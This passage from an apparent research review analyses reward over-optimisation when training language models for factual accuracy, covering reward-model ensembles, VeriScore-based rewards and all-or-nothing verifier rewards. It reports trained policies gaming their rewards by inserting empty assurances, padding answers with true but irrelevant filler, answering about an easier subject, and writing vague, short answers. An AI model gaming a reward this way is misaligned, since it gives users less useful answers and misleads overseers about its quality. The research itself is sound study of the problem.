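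Let r* be the true reward, rᵢ the score from member i, and r̄ the average score over all the training runs that could have occurred. The error of the mean of k members is

(1/k) Σ rᵢ − r* = (r̄ − r*) + (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)

The second term contains what is specific to each run. Because the runs are independent, its mean square is σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of a single run's score, so its typical size shrinks as 1/√k. The first term does not depend on k, so adding members does not change it.

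The proof then converts an error in the reward into a loss of true reward. For policies trained to the optimum on two rewards r and s, the average true rewards differ by at most

C × (standard deviation of r*) × √E[(r − s)²]

where both the standard deviation and the average E are over the starting model's answers. As members are added, the policy approaches the one that training on r̄ would produce. If r̄ equals the true reward, this is the ideal policy. Otherwise it is a policy that exploits the errors in r̄. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this result to explain why ensembles in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it.

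For example, suppose reward models from different training runs overrate invented prizes by one point on average, and their individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging five models reduces this standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1. The shared one-point error remains in both cases, and at β = 0.5 it multiplies the odds of an invented prize by 7.4.

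The choice of training runs determines which errors count as shared. Suppose the error of each reward model has three independent parts: D from the data and methods common to all of them, P from the pretraining seed and F from the fine-tuning seed. The variance of the mean's error is then

fine-tune ensemble of five: Var(D) + Var(P) + Var(F)/5

pretrain ensemble of five: Var(D) + Var(P)/5 + Var(F)/5

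This explains why pretrain ensembles did better on the preference tasks. It may also explain why lists and long summaries persisted, since such errors probably belong to D.

The theorem gives only a weak practical guarantee. The constant C can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest possible absolute score. If scores lie between −1 and 1, this limit is 109 for β = 0.5 but nearly five billion for β = 0.1. Even with β = 0.5, unbiased members, and standard deviations of 0.5 for both the true reward and the members' errors, guaranteeing an average loss below 0.1 would take about 75,000 reward models. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test any. In their experiments with single reward models, PPO and GRPO ended well short of the theoretical optimum, so the assumption of a perfectly trained policy doesn't hold in practice.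 The theorem also covers only the mean of the members' scores, not worst-case scores or variance penalties.

### Judges from different families

Models from different developers should share fewer errors than five versions of T5. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. A small Qwen model wrote solutions, and an evaluator model received each one with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

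The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. The test was limited because one evaluator was the policy, which changed during training, and because the researchers tried only the mean. A worst-case rule would have given more weight to any evaluator that rejected the templates.

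Correct answers provide outside evidence that the scores cannot. Including them in the evaluator's prompt for just 1% of training questions largely prevented the collapse, and with 10%, accuracy stayed stable.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimates how much independent information such a panel contains. If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then k members are worth

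k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one audit, a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth no more than 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

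In a separate audit on school mathematics, five reward models scored 32 solutions per problem, all written by a very weak model. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 10.0% of problems, although 36.7% had at least one correct solution. On average, using five reward models instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. No other rule for combining scores clearly beat the mean.

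### From news articles to biographies

Nobody appears to have published a test of reward-model ensembles on biographies or plot summaries. Kang and colleagues used only one reward model at a time. The nearest case is a baseline in *RLAC* (2025), which trained policies on biographies using 120 topics and tested them on another 50. The baseline took its reward from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that gives each answer a single score. The policy moved further from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy. This is another failure of a single reward model, and it doesn't show whether an ensemble would have done better.

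The news task is an imperfect substitute because it measures faithfulness to an article rather than truth. The reference summary of the court report calls the defendant a former Premier League footballer, but the article never mentions the Premier League. A judge of faithfulness should reject that claim even if it is true. It should also accept a claim that repeats an error in the article.

The tendency to shorten answers should carry over only in part. When the reward measures whether a whole summary follows from its source, every extra claim risks lowering the score. Under the reward that Kang and colleagues used, adding a claim that is more than 60% likely to be true still raises the expected reward, so the policy would lose reward by dropping facts it can state reliably.

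Shared errors could well be worse for biographies than for news summaries. On the news task, each ensemble member is given the article and only has to interpret it correctly. Members that judge a biography using only what they learned in training may all default to similar judgments when they lack the relevant facts, so they would disagree little on the biographies they have the least information about.

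Different pretraining might still help with obscure people who appear somewhere in the training text. The T5 models were trained on different samples of web text, so one sample could have included the politician when the other four did not. Suppose the four models without that text give any claim about her a 70% chance of being true, and the fifth gives the invented prize 5%. The mean is 57%, just below the 60% needed to make the claim worth stating, and the worst case is 5%. Either rule would train the policy to leave the prize out.

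With a cautious default, the same ensemble would teach the policy to omit true claims. If the four uninformed members assign a default probability of 20% to a prize the person really won, and the informed member assigns 95%, the mean is only 35% and the policy learns to leave the prize out. An experiment on biographies would therefore need to vary the default as well as the pretraining.

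## Checking every claim in a biography, and what the policy learns instead

Reward models without access to sources, alone or in an ensemble, often cannot distinguish an invented prize from a real one. In work released in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Chen and colleagues at Meta replaced the trained reward model with a fact-checking program. For every answer the policy writes during training, the program extracts the claims, runs a web search on each one, and uses a language model to assess whether the results support it. An invented prize should then add nothing to the reward. But the policy could still raise its score without writing a better answer, either by leaving things out or by adding true statements that had little to do with the question.

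### A web search for every claim

The program is a faster version of VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*. FActScore treats everything in an answer as a claim that a source can confirm or refute. That suits biographies, but answers to other questions also contain advice, examples and opinions. VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state of affairs. It works sentence by sentence, using the neighbouring sentences to replace words such as "she" with a name so that each claim makes sense by itself. It then searches Google with each claim, and a verifier reads up to ten results and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

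A claim that VeriScore marks as unsupported may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true fact about a minor politician that no search result mentions counts against an answer as much as a made-up one.

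The original program took about two minutes per answer because it did most of this work in sequence. Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences to the claim extractor at once, ran the searches at the same time and checked the claims in a batch, which cut the average to less than five seconds. Their training run needed about 16,000 answers, four for each of about 4,000 questions. Scoring them one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, but 22 hours at five seconds. The faster version still does as much work, and the scoring alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar speed-up for VeriScore, from 234.5 seconds to 10.9, with about 33 searches either way.

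### Saying less, or saying something beside the point

A policy can raise its factual precision by cutting an answer down to a few safe facts, and the first stage of training in a Meta study had this effect. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Average precision on six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

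*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from a comparison of five published methods, all retrained on the same Llama model. One of them, FAITH, uses short question-and-answer pairs, and the resulting model also answered requests for a biography in a few words. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims but had the highest precision in the comparison.

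The other way to raise precision is to write about something easier. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their policy who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the New York lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation in the 1970s. The policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered a long list of correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

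Amatya and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model on a similar reward. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model responded that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple, and when asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

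A perfect fact-checker would approve most of these statements, so a better verifier would not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with rewards based on a checklist of desired features. Even when a strong judge applied the checklist, the trained model scored higher than the original model but lost when similarly strong judges compared the two models' answers without the checklist.

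### A reward with three parts

To discourage both kinds of evasion, Chen and colleagues used the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that are supported. The first term is almost the factual precision; the added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, with a logarithm that makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. W, which measures relevance, is 1 if the original Llama model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Llama writes its own answer to the question before comparing the policy's answer with the reference. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. The policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, but VeriScore is applied only to the answer. An output that does not correctly separate the reasoning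 from the answer gets a reward of −1.

The precision term has a simple rule for when another claim is worth adding. Suppose the new claim has a probability p of finding support. The expected value of the term becomes (F + p)/(T + 2), which is higher than before if

(F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2)

and this simplifies to

p > F/(T + 1)

A new claim therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current value of the term. The biography of Marie Curie with six true claims out of eight has a value of 6/9, so a ninth claim needs a chance above 67%.

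Kang and colleagues' reward has a fixed threshold of 60%, but here the threshold depends on how good the answer already is. If one of four claims about a small-town mayor is supported, the value is 1/5, and adding a guess with a 25% chance of being right raises the expected score. Under Kang and colleagues' reward, the same guess would lower the score by 1.75 points on average. If every claim the policy can make about her has a 25% chance of being right, the expected value for T claims is 0.25 × T/(T + 1), which rises as the policy adds more. Amatya and colleagues also point out that, at a fixed precision, this term favours answers with more claims.

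The rule also explains the answer about Wildes. The single correct claim that he was an immigration attorney scores 1/2, and adding 20 correct facts about immigration law raises the score to 21/22, or 0.95. Winning the comparison against the reference answer would raise the short answer's score only to 0.6 with μ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiment. An answer that only admits ignorance makes no claims, so it can score at most 0.1. The relevance term is too small to change which answer scores higher in a case like this, although it can decide between answers closer in precision.

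The detail term lowers the threshold for new claims. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the threshold is 73% without this term, 72% with λ = 0.01 and 65% with λ = 0.1.

### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate policy with each combination of terms. The figures below are averages over the six test sets. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

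| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
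| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this table, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, even though training for precision alone is usually expected to make answers less detailed, as the paper warns. The increase is larger when measured from the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started with, which averaged 17.5. That model's precision term was roughly 0.55, so adding any claim with a better chance than that of being supported raised the expected score. The policy could therefore gain as much by adding safe claims as by deleting doubtful ones.

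The falling win rate suggests that many of the added claims were of little use. The reward for precision and detail raised both measures of factuality above their levels with precision alone, yet GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers only 36.9% of the time. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This is over-optimisation if the true reward is the overall quality of an answer, but not if it is only the number and share of correct claims.

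The change is surprisingly large, given that λ = 0.01 gives the detail term very little weight. Going from 30 to 38 supported claims increases this term's contribution to the reward by only about 0.002, much less than an ordinary difference in precision between two answers. The table gives a single result for each reward, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap.

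The effect of the relevance term is easier to accept. Adding the term raised the win rate by 11 percentage points compared with precision alone and lowered precision by less than two points. Part of that improvement may be specific to the test, since both the training judge and GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the original model's. With λ = 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again even though the reward still included the relevance term.

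A published example compares the original model with the policy from the better version of training on a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model gave a false founding date, a false founder and an invented number of emergency visits per year. The trained policy gave the correct year, 1736, left out the founder and the number of visits, and added the hospital's address. It also wrote that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties", a claim that is relevant, almost certain to be supported, and true of most large hospitals.

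### Counting only the claims that matter

A more direct remedy would be to give credit only for claims that are both correct and relevant. F for the long answer about Wildes would then be 1/22 instead of 21/22. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a similar rule for the opposite problem, in which a policy earns a reward for covering the items on a checklist and can do so while filling its answer with poor material. The paper proposes a reward that combines coverage with precision, and counts a piece of text towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary.

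Someone still has to decide what an answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts from source documents by relevance and importance, so that omitting a central fact lowers the score more than omitting a minor one. This measure would heavily penalise a biography of Wildes that never mentioned Lennon. However, it is an evaluation method and would need to be tested separately as a training reward.

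### Results on biographies

Chen and colleagues trained the policy they present as their main result with the precision and relevance terms but without the detail term. On biographies, its precision was 47.1%, compared with 25.9% for the original model, and the average number of supported claims per biography rose from 10.3 to 14.8. These averages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 30 per biography to about 17, which is still more than half of the policy's claims.

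Half of the gain in precision came from the initial fine-tuning, which raised it to 36.5% but reduced the number of supported claims to 8.9. Reinforcement learning produced the other half and raised the number of supported claims above its original level. GPT-4o preferred the final policy's biographies to the original model's in 59.8% of cases.

Biographies were largely a new task for this policy. Llama 4 generated the training questions, and the published examples concern subjects such as credit card interest and oil spills, not people. The policy seems to have learned to leave out doubtful details in general. But the ablation figures are averages over all six test sets, so they do not show how much the relevance term mattered for biographies.

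### Learning from ranked pairs instead

Before anyone used VeriScore as a live reward, researchers had trained models on pairs of answers ranked by factuality. They scored all the answers before training began, so scoring speed mattered less. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training.

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, given earlier. Solving it for the reward gives

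r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The second part is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Putting the difference into the loss for training a reward model on preferences gives

−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)))

where w is the preferred answer and l the other one. Training reduces this loss by making w more probable relative to l than it was under the reference model.

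In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied the method to biographies. They had a Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored them with FActScore. They then formed up to 45 pairs per person and labelled the biography with the higher precision in each pair as preferred. On 59 other people, the trained version of Llama 2 7B made 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 incorrect ones per biography, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 for the supervised model.

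Tian and colleagues also had people check the facts, and the results are some of the best evidence that training against an automatic checker can improve real accuracy. For biographies by the older Llama 1 7B, the human estimate of precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, and FActScore's from 66.9% to 92.1%. FActScore was about eight points too high both before and after training, so it measured the improvement closely. Tian and colleagues also report that essentially all the claims were about the right person. The trained models used simpler, less conversational sentences, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. The subjects were all well known, so these results show little about people on whom the model has little information.

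The source of the preferred answers also matters. According to *FLAME* (2024), DPO improved factuality when the model wrote both answers in each pair and FActScore ranked them. When a version of the model with access to documents wrote the preferred answers, DPO produced more errors than supervised fine-tuning alone. Those answers were more accurate but contained facts the model did not know, and training towards them probably taught it to state such facts without the documents. Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples predicts this result.

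Gains on biographies may not carry over to other questions. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained models on pairs of biographies with several preference algorithms. Nearly all the algorithms improved the FActScore of new biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of questions.

Chen and colleagues used DPO as a baseline, trained on 3,700 pairs of answers to their own varied questions. For each question they took the two answers that differed most in precision, provided that the difference exceeded ten percentage points and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They limited the length difference because the more precise answer is usually shorter, and without the limit the model had learned to write much shorter answers.

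| Training | Biographies: precision | Supported claims | Win rate | All six tests: precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.9% | 10.3 | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 36.5% | 8.9 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 46.6% | 12.1 | 48.3% | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 47.1% | 14.8 | 59.8% | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

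DPO achieved almost the same precision as GRPO but a far lower average win rate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone while the GRPO reward also included relevance. The closest match for DPO is the GRPO policy trained only for precision, which had a win rate of 43.5%, about six points higher than DPO's. The other 11 points of the gap come from adding relevance to the reward, and a researcher could also use relevance to choose DPO pairs.

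### Attempts to repeat the results

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for its own method. It scored the results by combining precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target number. On biographies, this score rose from 48.2 to 55.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the model used at Meta. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose by about four points for the largest, hardly changed for the middle one and fell by three for the smallest. An all-or-nothing reward produced similar results in the same test. The combined score does not measure relevance, so some of the improvement could come from true but irrelevant claims.

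The rerun by Amatya and colleagues was less successful. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights, so they describe the result as a test of a tenth of the training, not of the full method. The short run does not fully explain the result, because fine-tuning on the data released by Meta also left precision on biographies almost unchanged, at 35.3% compared with 35.1% for the original model. Chen and colleagues had reported a gain of more than ten points from that stage. The limited weight updates may be one reason for the difference.

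Their rerun of the *FLAME* method on a 70-billion-parameter model produced more accurate biographies than ordinary preference training, but the gain was 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. A judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to those of the ordinary version only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. Both the judge and the reward models differed from the originals, which may explain part of the drop.

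Amatya and colleagues also counted filler, their term for supported claims that do not address the question. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the policy trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, and answers with more filler earned higher rewards. This confirms that the reward favours filler, but it does not show that the policy learned to write it during this short run, since the original model wrote about 1.4 filler claims per biography and the trained one about 1.1. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference. The judge preferred the policy's answer in about a third of cases, so the term contributed only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

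### How far to trust the checker

Chen and colleagues used only automatic judges, with no human checks of the facts or the quality of the answers. A large Llama model extracted and checked claims during training, while VeriScore's own smaller models did so in the final evaluation. Using different models makes it less likely that the policy merely exploited the quirks of one verifier. Both verifiers, however, depend on Google results and give full credit to true statements that do not answer the question.

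In the most relevant human evaluation, by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. ChatGPT, when used as a checker in FActScore, mostly made the opposite error of accepting false claims. VeriScore's errors are safer for reinforcement learning because invented claims are seldom rewarded, but they may teach the policy to leave out true facts that are hard to find online.

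VeriScore can also count a repeated statement as two supported claims, as it did in one biography with two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader. It also accepted bare song titles as claims about a singer. A relevance filter would remove some of these claims, but the one Amatya and colleagues tested was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so using it in the reward would also penalise many useful facts.

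The labelled claims came from models with little or no training against VeriScore. If a policy were rewarded over thousands of steps for claims that pass VeriScore, a larger share of its passing claims might well be false. Nobody has yet published a human check of such a policy's biographies.

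## Rewarding only answers in which no error is found

When the reward is based on the share of supported claims, a policy can offset a false claim, such as an invented prize, by adding true sentences about something else. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this, because adding true sentences doesn't remove an error that a verifier has found. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presents such a method, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, whose first results date from October 2025. An answer gets a reward of 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise.

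In its developers' tests, the method reduced errors in biographies more than a VeriScore reward did and hardly affected the general quality of answers. But the reward gives no credit for detail, and the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too weak.

### One check of the whole answer

The developers took training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept those that called for checkable facts. Before training, they ran a Google search for each prompt, stored up to ten relevant pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search selects eight passages of about 512 tokens each from the stored pages, roughly 3,000 words in all. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, processes the prompt, the passages and the complete answer in a single pass and returns a score with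 a brief reason.

The verifier's instructions list wrong dates, names, places and causes as errors, but not omissions. They also allow any statement that the passages neither confirm nor contradict, whereas VeriScore would count such a statement as unsupported. An answer of "I don't know" gets the full reward.

The earlier biography of Marie Curie, with six true claims and two false ones, would earn 0 if the passages covered either mistake. If they covered both, correcting only the claim about the Nobel Prize would leave the reward at 0. Correcting the place of death as well would raise it to 1, but so would deleting everything except "Marie Curie was a physicist".

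### Every uncertain claim lowers the expected reward

Suppose an answer contains n claims, each independently correct with probability p, and the verifier catches every error. The expected reward is then the probability that all the claims are correct:

pⁿ

If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing the error check, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time, one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time, and one with no claims always passes.

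Adding a claim that has a probability q of being correct multiplies the expected reward by q. The expected reward therefore stays the same if the claim is certain to be correct and falls otherwise. Under the reward Kang and colleagues used, adding a claim raised the expected reward if the claim was likely enough to be correct.

The incentive to leave out claims is strongest in answers that are already likely to be error-free. Adding a guess with a 50% chance of being right lowers the expected reward by 0.30 for the five-claim answer but by only 0.06 for the 20-claim answer, because the longer answer would probably have failed anyway.

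A policy that writes very poor answers may learn nothing from this reward. The policy writes a group of eight answers to each prompt, and an algorithm such as GRPO learns from the group only when some answers pass and others fail. If every answer has 20 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, about 65% of groups contain at least one passing answer. At 50%, only about one group in 130,000 does. These figures are too low for real text, where errors tend to occur together and the verifier misses some of them.

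### How the KL penalty protects detail

Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping uncertain details. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so the probabilities of all passing answers rise by the same factor. If a detailed biography and a vague one both pass, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model.

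In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that as the KL coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model restricted to passing answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* makes the similar theoretical claim that its method preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

The level of detail can still fall. Suppose the starting model writes five-claim and 20-claim answers equally often, again with a 90% chance that each claim is correct. Among the answers that pass, 83% have five claims, so the average number of claims falls from 12.5 to 7.6. This happens without the policy exploiting any mistake by the verifier, because longer answers are more likely to contain an error.

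On short questions, the same selection can work very well. If the starting model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 9% of the time and abstains 1% of the time, removing the wrong answers leaves it correct about 99% of the time. If it answers another question wrongly 95% of the time and otherwise abstains, it will always abstain after the wrong answers are removed. The policy therefore keeps answering questions it usually gets right, even though abstaining would earn at least as much reward.

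The results on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, fit this account. Training reduced Qwen3 8B's share of wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its share of correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not made it less able to answer correctly.

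### Comparison with VeriScore on biographies

The developers trained Qwen3 8B separately with the binary reward, a VeriScore reward and a general quality judge. The table shows the average share of claims counted as wrong in each biography and the scores on two tests of general answer quality, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both tests, a language model judges the answers, and the scores are adjusted for length or style.

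| Reward | Biographies: claims wrong | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| General quality judge | 80.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary | 45.8% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Using the quality judge's score as the reward made biographies less accurate without clearly improving general quality. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the score by only 0.1. Such a reward does little to train a policy to be accurate if longer, more elaborate answers score higher.

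Training with the binary reward reduced the number of false claims with almost no loss of correct ones. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to five. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have removed nearly five correct ones. Error rates calculated from these counts are lower than those in the table, probably because the table averages the percentages of separate biographies, which gives a short, poor biography as much weight as a long, accurate one.

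The binary reward's advantage over VeriScore varied. With Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, the binary reward left 46.5% of biography claims wrong, compared with 61.1% for VeriScore. But on WildHallucinations, a test that emphasises rare subjects of many kinds, the two rewards were nearly equal with the 8B model, at 29.2% and 29.5%. VeriScore also reduced quality less in the 4B model, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4.

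The developers stopped training the VeriScore policy after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because further training harmed general quality. More steps might have made the policy's biographies more accurate. But the evaluation extracted and checked claims with the same instructions as the VeriScore reward, which should have favoured this policy.

The VeriScore reward in this experiment also appears to have measured only the share of claims that were supported. Some of the gap on AlpacaEval might therefore disappear if the binary reward were compared with the version Chen and colleagues used, which includes a relevance term.

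### Very short answers under a weak penalty

The policy's answers stayed informative with a KL coefficient of 0.003. When the coefficient was 0.001, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors but lowered its AlpacaEval score. This is over-optimisation if the true reward includes usefulness.

The formula for the optimal policy cannot explain why such a small change in β mattered. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e³³³ at β = 0.003 and by e¹⁰⁰⁰ at β = 0.001. Both factors are so large that the two optimal policies would be practically identical.

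A more likely explanation is that a real policy cannot reach this optimum because it cannot identify exactly which of its claims are false. Suppose it can only write fewer claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. Going from 20 claims to five raises the expected reward by 0.47. The change is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.47/β to the KL divergence, which is about 156 at β = 0.003 and 469 at β = 0.001. The weaker penalty therefore allows a much larger shift towards short answers.

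Dymetman makes a more general argument of this kind using an example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and gives the passing outputs in nearly the same proportions as the starting model. Another passes 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the training objective. Dymetman expects a weak penalty to push real policies towards a small number of passing answers. For biographies, those answers could well be short and vague.

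*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* states in its plain-language summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". The result at β = 0.001 contradicts this, at least for shorter answers. The reward itself does not penalise a vague biography, since a sentence such as "she served her community for many years" is very unlikely to contradict a web page. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the policy did not exploit this weakness much when the developers chose a suitable KL coefficient.

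### Three alternatives that the policy exploited

The developers also tried three related rewards, which help to show what matters in the design.

The first gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Answer quality still fell, so a binary score alone is not enough. For example, a biography with 4 supported claims out of 10 fails this rule. Adding 3 safe generalities raises it to 7 out of 13, so it passes even though all 6 unsupported claims remain.

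Another alternative reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. With this reward, the policy learned to add correct but less relevant statements. If the documents contradict one of five claims, the score is 0.8, and adding 15 true claims about something else raises it to 0.95. The binary reward would be 0 for both answers.

In the remaining alternative, the same verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain writing styles. With a rating, style can affect the reward even when two answers are equally accurate. If one gets 8 and the other 9, training reinforces the second. Under the binary reward, both would usually get 1 and neither would have an advantage.

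The binary reward discourages padding because one detected error cancels the credit for everything else in the answer. The policy also gains less by tailoring its answers to the verifier. Neither property discourages short answers, and a verifier that sometimes flags true claims as errors would encourage them. If it flagged 2% of true claims, an entirely correct answer with five claims would pass about 90% of the time, but one with 20 claims would pass only about 67% of the time.

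### Stricter checks and attempts to repeat the results

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, which also gives 0 if any sentence lacks support. They trained Qwen3 4B and a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They measured what an answer left out by comparing it with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover.

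In early runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues therefore added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The results below include that penalty and are averages over four tests, two of which use biographies. The combined reward gives 50% of its weight to having no unsupported sentence, 40% to covering the checklist and 10% to winning a comparison with the original model's answer.

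| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen, all-or-nothing | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Qwen, combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Llama, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Llama, all-or-nothing | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Llama, combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Models trained with the all-or-nothing reward wrote more error-free answers but left out much of what readers would have wanted to know. Models trained with the combined reward lost part of that gain in accuracy but covered more of the checklist than the original models had. This is possible because an answer that covers the important points still receives some reward if one sentence is wrong.

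Simply rewarding more detail seems to be less effective. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes policies that avoided errors by giving overly brief answers. A reward for being more informative than the original model did little to raise the number of claims. A reward based on the number of claims raised it but did not resolve the conflict between detail and accuracy.

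These experiments show that a model can exploit an all-or-nothing reward by writing short answers, even with a safeguard against the shortest ones. But they do not show that the original binary reward would shorten answers as much, because counting unsupported sentences as failures makes long answers more likely to fail, and Wang and colleagues do not report a KL coefficient.

The developers had reported that the share of supported claims in Qwen3 8B's biographies rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. Luo and colleagues did not reproduce this increase in their rerun, which included the original binary reward. The share was 30.7% before training, 29.6% with the binary reward and 29.7% with VeriScore. Llama 3.1 8B did improve, from 41.4% to 44.3% with the binary reward and 44.2% with VeriScore. Across all five models, results with the two rewards differed by at most one percentage point on this measure.

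Luo and colleagues do not report how long they trained these baselines or which KL coefficient they used, so their rerun may not have closely matched the original experiment. Scores from different evaluations are also hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues, who did not test the binary reward, found that changing the source of evidence or the judge affected factuality scores more than any of the five training methods they studied did. The evidence for the large gain on biographies therefore still comes from the developers' own experiment.

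### When the documents are silent

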